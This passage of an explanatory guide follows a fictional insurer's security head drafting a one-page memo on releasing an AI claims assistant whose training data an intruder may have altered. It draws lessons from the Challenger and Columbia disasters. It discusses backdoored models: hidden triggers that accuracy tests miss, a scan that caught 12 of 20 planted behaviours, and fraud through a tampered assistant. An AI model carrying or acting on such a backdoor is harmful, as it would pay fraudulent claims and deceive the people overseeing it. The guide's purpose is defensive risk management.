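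Unlike the participants in these experiments, executives can ask questions. That should help, but only when they suspect they have misunderstood something. Kent and his board discovered their problem because one reader happened to ask what the phrase meant.

They also have more at stake. An executive who has promised a launch date may want the probability to be low, but it is unclear how much this affects their reading. One of the climate researchers told FERN that people let their opinions affect how they interpret probability words. However, van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to migration did not change how people responded to uncertainty. Neither study involved people who could lose a bonus, as an executive might.

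Trust may also work differently inside a company. Participants in the trust experiments judged civil servants and statisticians they had never met, while a risk owner may have worked with the assessor for years and will remember earlier estimates that turned out badly. The experiments also measured whether people believed a number, not whether they made better decisions with it.

The insurer can easily check how its own leaders read an assessment. Before they discuss it, each of them could write down the probability of tampering they took from the text and the option they think it supports. If one writes 1 per cent and another writes 30 per cent, the assessor needs to rewrite the text before anyone uses it to decide.

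## Writing the recommendation for leadership

The assessor may get little of the leaders' time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells security staff who report to directors that a board is more likely to give cyber security 15 minutes than a two-hour workshop (*Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk*, 2024). Its guidance recommends opening with a summary of the whole argument, avoiding jargon, and grading the likelihood and impact of each risk, with numbers where possible. It also says that executives make most decisions and boards oversee them. The insurer's assessor should therefore write one page for the executive who runs claims, copy it to the board, and attach the full assessment for anyone who wants to check it.

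### The memo

The dates and job titles below are invented, like the rest of the example. The memo assumes that the 14 unlogged days came first and that their logs expired.

> **To:** Head of claims. **From:** Head of security. **Version 1,** Friday 2 October 2026
>
> **Decision needed by 5 p.m. on Monday 5 October.** Should we release the claims assistant on Tuesday? If you have not decided by then, it stays off.
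>
> **Recommendation.** Release it on Tuesday with payment limits. By Friday 9 October we will compare the data it learned from with an offline copy, at a cost of $50,000. You then decide again.
>
> **What we know.** From 3 August to 11 September, an intruder was able to change that data. We checked the change logs from 17 August onwards and found no tampering. We also scanned the finished assistant and found no hidden behaviour, but in a trial the scan caught only 12 of 20 hidden behaviours that we had planted.
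>
> **What we do not know.** We do not know who the intruder was, or what they did from 3 to 16 August. The logs for those days have expired and we cannot recover them. The comparison can still show whether the data changed. We expect it to find about 95 per cent of any tampering.
>
> **Likelihood.** The chance that the intruder altered the data is between 0.2 and 7.1 per cent. We have low confidence in this range, because our experts' starting estimates differ by a factor of ten.
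>
> **Reasonable worst case.** An altered assistant could pay fraudulent claims. With the limits, we could lose $800,000 by Friday, or $4 million if nobody noticed for 20 days. Without them, 20 days could cost $40 million. A smaller fraud might cost $50,000 with the limits and $200,000 without. Leaked records, wrongly refused claims and legal penalties would be extra.
>
> **Alternatives.** Full release would save another $10,000 a day, but is cheaper on average only if the chance of tampering is below 0.83 per cent. Retraining first would cost $1.2 million and take 30 days. Keeping the assistant off until Friday would cost $80,000 in lost savings.
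>
> **Conditions.** The payment software blocks payments above $200 that no person has approved, and stops the assistant at $200,000 a day. A person confirms every refusal. The assistant can open only the claim file it is working on. Staff show this weekend that they can switch it off. Its permission to pay claims ends on 4 November unless you renew it.
>
> **What would change this advice.** If we find altered data, we will stop the assistant and retrain it. If we can explain every difference and the top of the range falls below 0.5 per cent, we will recommend lifting the limits. If the intruder could have changed the payment software, we will stop the assistant until engineers have rebuilt that software. If we have no clear result by Friday, the limits stay.
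>
> **Disagreement.** Our fraud investigator would keep the assistant off until Friday, because a fraud ring could start using it on the first day.
>
> **Decision.** I accept / do not accept the risk of release under these conditions. Name, signature, date and time:

### Reasons for the order and wording

The memo opens with the decision and deadline so that the head of claims knows what to look for in the rest. It also states what happens if nobody decides, because the engineers might otherwise take silence as permission to release the system.

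Putting the recommendation before the evidence may bias how the head of claims reads the likelihood estimate, but a busy reader may never reach a recommendation at the bottom of the page. Giving the estimate its own paragraph, with no advice in it, reduces this bias.

The paragraph on what is known contains only facts and the results of named checks. The next paragraph separates the logs, which nobody can recover, from the state of the data, which the engineers can still check. The memo sets a second decision for Friday because of that difference. If 1,200 examples differ from the offline copy, reviewers will have to explain about 300 a day and may not finish by then. The memo therefore also covers what to do if there is no clear result on Friday.

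The memo gives the likelihood as a numerical range because readers in experiments often misunderstood probability words. It gives confidence in a separate sentence so that readers don't mistake "low confidence" for "low probability". It also includes the 0.83 per cent break-even point, because the range is of little use to readers unless they know that the cheapest option changes within it.

The memo gives the worst case in dollars for two periods. Before the second decision, the assistant could wrongly pay at most $800,000, which is four days at the daily limit, provided the limit works. In the second period, the head of claims risks losing $4 million if the comparison misses the tampering. An executive without authority to accept a $4 million loss should pass the memo to someone who has it.

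The assessor left some doubts off the page, which only needs those that could change the choice. For example, if the intruder was more likely to act in the first 14 days, the top of the range might be 9.2 per cent instead of 7.1. Restricted release would still be the best choice, so this doubt can go in the attachment.

The expiry date is there because people forget about risks they have accepted. When the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA had 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most serious category and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), more than 36 per cent of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

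The signature line makes one person answerable. The NCSC cites research in which 80 per cent of boards did not realise they were accountable for cyber risk. It also reminds security staff that they can advise on risk but can't decide how much the organisation should accept.

The NCSC's advice to be "upbeat and positive" suits a routine progress report better than this memo. In the same guidance, the NCSC recommends honest, matter-of-fact assessments and warns against glossing over risks, and that advice should take priority here.

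### Three sentences to correct

The three sentences on the left could all appear in a draft of the memo. Each is defensible, but a reader could take any of them to mean that the assistant is safe.

| Draft | Correction |
|---|---|
| "There is no evidence of tampering." | "We searched the change logs for 17 August to 11 September and found no tampering. The search would probably have found nine in ten changes made on those days. We have no logs for 3 to 16 August." |
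| "The risk is low." | "The chance that the intruder altered the data is between 0.2 and 7.1 per cent. If they did, the assistant could wrongly pay out up to $40 million in 20 days without limits, or $4 million with them." |
| "The model passed all tests." | "The assistant handled 2,000 old claims accurately. This test would reveal general damage but almost certainly not a backdoor. A scan for backdoors found none, but we estimate that it would miss more than half of all tampering." |

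The first correction adds the logs searched, the dates covered and the search's chance of success, which the draft omits. Over all 40 days, the search had about a 59 per cent chance of finding tampering if there was any, so a clean result is worth reporting but is only weak evidence that there was none. Hugging Face used the "no evidence" wording in its first statement about the July intrusion. It explained how it had used AI to analyse a log of the intruder's actions, but not how it had checked its public models, datasets and Spaces for tampering.

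"Low risk" could mean that tampering is unlikely, that it would do little harm, or that the average loss is small. At the top of the range, the average loss is $2.84 million from full release and about $0.28 million from restricted release. Someone could call either figure "low", and an executive who heard only that word would have no reason to pay for the restrictions.

Ten accuracy tests that never include the trigger reveal no more about a backdoor than one does, but "passed all tests" makes the number of tests sound important.

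### Challenger: advice that changed overnight

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the O-rings, rubber seals in the boosters' joints, would seal too slowly in the cold. They recommended a minimum seal temperature of 53°F, the lowest on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

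The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how that advice changed during a conference call. NASA managers disputed the engineers' reading of the data, and one said he was appalled but would not launch over the company's objection. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. A senior executive asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

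Thiokol's managers did have a technical argument, since O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. But contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, and that night the burden was reversed. Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and said he did not realise this until several days later. The engineer Roger Boisjoly felt the change during the meeting, but lacked the data to put a number on his concern.

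Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the company called the temperature data inconclusive and therefore recommended a launch. That reasoning was wrong, because inconclusive data don't support launching any more than they support waiting. The insurer's evidence is also inconclusive, so its memo has to justify release on the grounds that the payment limits keep the possible loss tolerable even if the intruder did alter the data.

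At about 5 a.m., a NASA project manager told his centre's director only that Thiokol had raised concerns about temperature and that the matter had been resolved in favour of launch. The two most senior officials in the launch chain never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The insurer can guard against this by numbering each version of the memo. If the recommendation changes, the new version should state the old recommendation, the new one and the evidence that justified the change, rather than just "resolved".

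### Estimates that differed a thousandfold

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also found that NASA's working engineers and management disagreed about the chance of losing a shuttle. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, gives the engineers' figure as roughly 1 in 100 and management's as 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

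Engineers disagreed with each other as well as with managers about the chance of a main engine failure. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300, NASA management 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. A leader who received only one of these figures would not have known about the others. This is why the insurer's memo mentions the tenfold disagreement between its experts.

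Feynman based his own estimate on the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed in 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that for a vehicle with a crew, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

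He also criticised the use of past success as proof of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of losing the shuttle, 24 flights in a row would still succeed about 79 per cent of the time. The clean record was therefore almost as compatible with the engineers' figure as with management's.

### Recording dissent

At the end of the Thiokol call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. Another NASA manager later testified that nobody had been restrained from speaking. But Boisjoly, who had argued strongly against the launch, says in an account published by the Online Ethics Center that the reversal upset him so much he does not remember hearing the question.

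An open invitation to object is a poor test of agreement. Before the memo goes out, the insurer's assessor should ask each specialist by name whether they support the recommendation and what they would do instead. Anyone who disagrees should write their own paragraph, because a colleague's summary will probably make the objection sound weaker.

The assessor should then answer the objection with figures where possible. The fraud investigator wants to wait until Friday, which would cost $80,000 in lost savings. If the chance of tampering is 7.1 per cent, waiting would prevent an average loss of at most about $57,000 (7.1 per cent of $800,000). Waiting would be cheaper only if the chance were above about 10 per cent. The investigator may still be right that the range is too low, but the head of claims can now see how far off it would have to be to make waiting cheaper.

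The person who decides has to know about any dissent, but recording it doesn't give every specialist a veto. Even Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and decide against it.

### Columbia: a warning at the bottom of a slide

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with a computer model and presented the results on slides while the shuttle was in orbit. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and its seven crew members died.

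One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". A manager could easily take this to mean the damage estimate was cautious. On the last line, the engineers gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the test. The foam was 640 times larger than anything in the model's test data. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later put the ratio at 400, which is still far too large for the model to be reliable.

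According to Stanford Magazine's *Elemental Evidence*, Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, began writing an analysis of the slides the day NASA put them online. The board later included much of it in its report. Tufte counted six levels of hierarchy for 11 short sentences, and five uses of "significant" or "significantly" with different meanings. He suggested the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models", which would have put the problem first. The article notes that not everyone accepts his analysis.

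The same could happen with the insurer's scan. If the result were titled "Scan confirms model integrity" and the last line read "detection rate 12/20 in trial", that line would be accurate but easy to miss. The memo puts the clean result and the 12 out of 20 in the same sentence, so anyone who copies one into a summary will notice the other.

Length was also a problem. The engineers' first briefing, already shortened to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes. When the subject reached the mission managers, it got three minutes. The board observed that information tends to get simpler as it moves up a hierarchy, and that weak signals can disappear altogether.

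A page of full sentences with the technical report attached meets the concerns of both the NCSC and the board. The NCSC advises using fewer words but also asks for a complete and balanced view, and the board objected to slides replacing technical reports. The person who wrote the full assessment should also write the one-page version, or at least check it, because they know which qualifications matter.

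Clear writing helps only if the memo reaches a reader who is willing to change the decision. A better slide might not have saved the shuttle Columbia, because the managers had already turned down a request for images of the wing, and the person leading their meetings rushed to conclude that there was no danger. Emails from worried engineers never reached the managers.

### How an AI release differs from a launch

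The insurer can reasonably go ahead despite doubts that should have stopped a shuttle launch. It can release the assistant with limits and switch it off, whereas NASA could not launch part of a shuttle or call it back after liftoff.

In other ways the insurer is worse off than NASA was. Soot and erosion on boosters from earlier flights had shown NASA that its seals were not working properly, while a backdoor may leave no sign until somebody uses it. A fraudster can also choose when to use it, whereas nobody controlled the cold weather. Waiting for a warmer day would have removed the danger that worried Thiokol's engineers, but waiting will help the insurer only if someone examines its data in the meantime.

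The Columbia board wanted operators of dangerous systems to prove that an operation is safe, rather than making engineers prove that it is unsafe. If the insurer applied this rule to tampering, it could never release anything, because nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor. But it can apply the rule to the payment limits, so the engineers should have to show before Tuesday that the software blocks a $201 payment.

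### Correcting the memo when facts change

Some of the memo will probably turn out to be wrong. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the July intrusion, Dubach argues that changing a public account is a failure only if it is done silently. He sorts claims into confirmed, assessed, unknown and corrected, where "assessed" means that a named source has interpreted the evidence.

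In one of his examples, Hugging Face corrected its wording on how long the intrusion lasted to separate the whole campaign, about four and a half days, from the activity inside its own systems, about two and a half. An investigator who used the wrong period would search the wrong logs, so even a small correction should reach everyone who relied on the original.

A correction should give the date and time, the old statement, the new one, the reason, and the effect on the decision. Suppose that on Wednesday the insurer's engineers discover that the offline copy was not offline throughout the intrusion:

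> **Correction to version 1, Wednesday 7 October, 3 p.m.** We wrote that the comparison should find about 95 per cent of any tampering. We have learned that a backup connected the offline copy to the network on 20 August, so the intruder may have altered it too. We withdraw the 95 per cent figure and are looking for an older copy. The likelihood range has not changed, because it did not depend on the comparison. We no longer expect to recommend lifting the limits on Friday.

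The last two sentences save the head of claims from working out what the news means. The assessor should send the correction to everyone who received version 1 and keep that version unaltered, so that a later reviewer can see what the head of claims knew on Monday.

All reports about one breach should also carry the same reference number. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the breaches that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed separately to tests run by one supplier, Irregular. Readers who saw four unrelated failures would worry about the models, but one faulty test environment is mainly a supplier management problem. The insurer's board could be misled in the same way if the security, claims and legal teams each reported the stolen key as a separate incident.

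### What legal review can change

Lawyers will probably want to read the memo before it goes out, because a regulator or a customer's lawyer may read it later. Their questions can make it more accurate. If the assessor has written "the intruder did not touch customer records", a lawyer may ask how anyone knows, and the answer may be that the team found no access in the logs it searched.

Legal review can also make a statement so narrow that it misleads. "We have not identified any unauthorised change to the training data" is easy to defend, but it repeats the first faulty sentence in more formal words. A lawyer might delete the mention of the 14 missing days as an unnecessary admission, or replace the likelihood range with "a limited risk" because a number could look bad in court. Each edit may be sensible for a public statement, but together they would remove the head of claims' reasons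 for choosing limits.

If a company announces only that its released software is clean, readers may not realise that the intruder could change the source code, as the intruder at Hugging Face could. Dubach recommends stating in separate sentences what an intruder read, what they could change and what reached the public. A lawyer can then check each statement separately.

The insurer should keep the internal memo separate from any public notice. Lawyers can correct the memo's wording, restrict who receives it and put their legal advice in a separate document. They should not remove a search date, a detection rate, a probability or a dissent without the assessor's agreement. If they insist, the memo should say that information is missing and who can supply it. The assessor should read the final version before it goes out, and withdraw their name if the memo no longer supports the recommendation.
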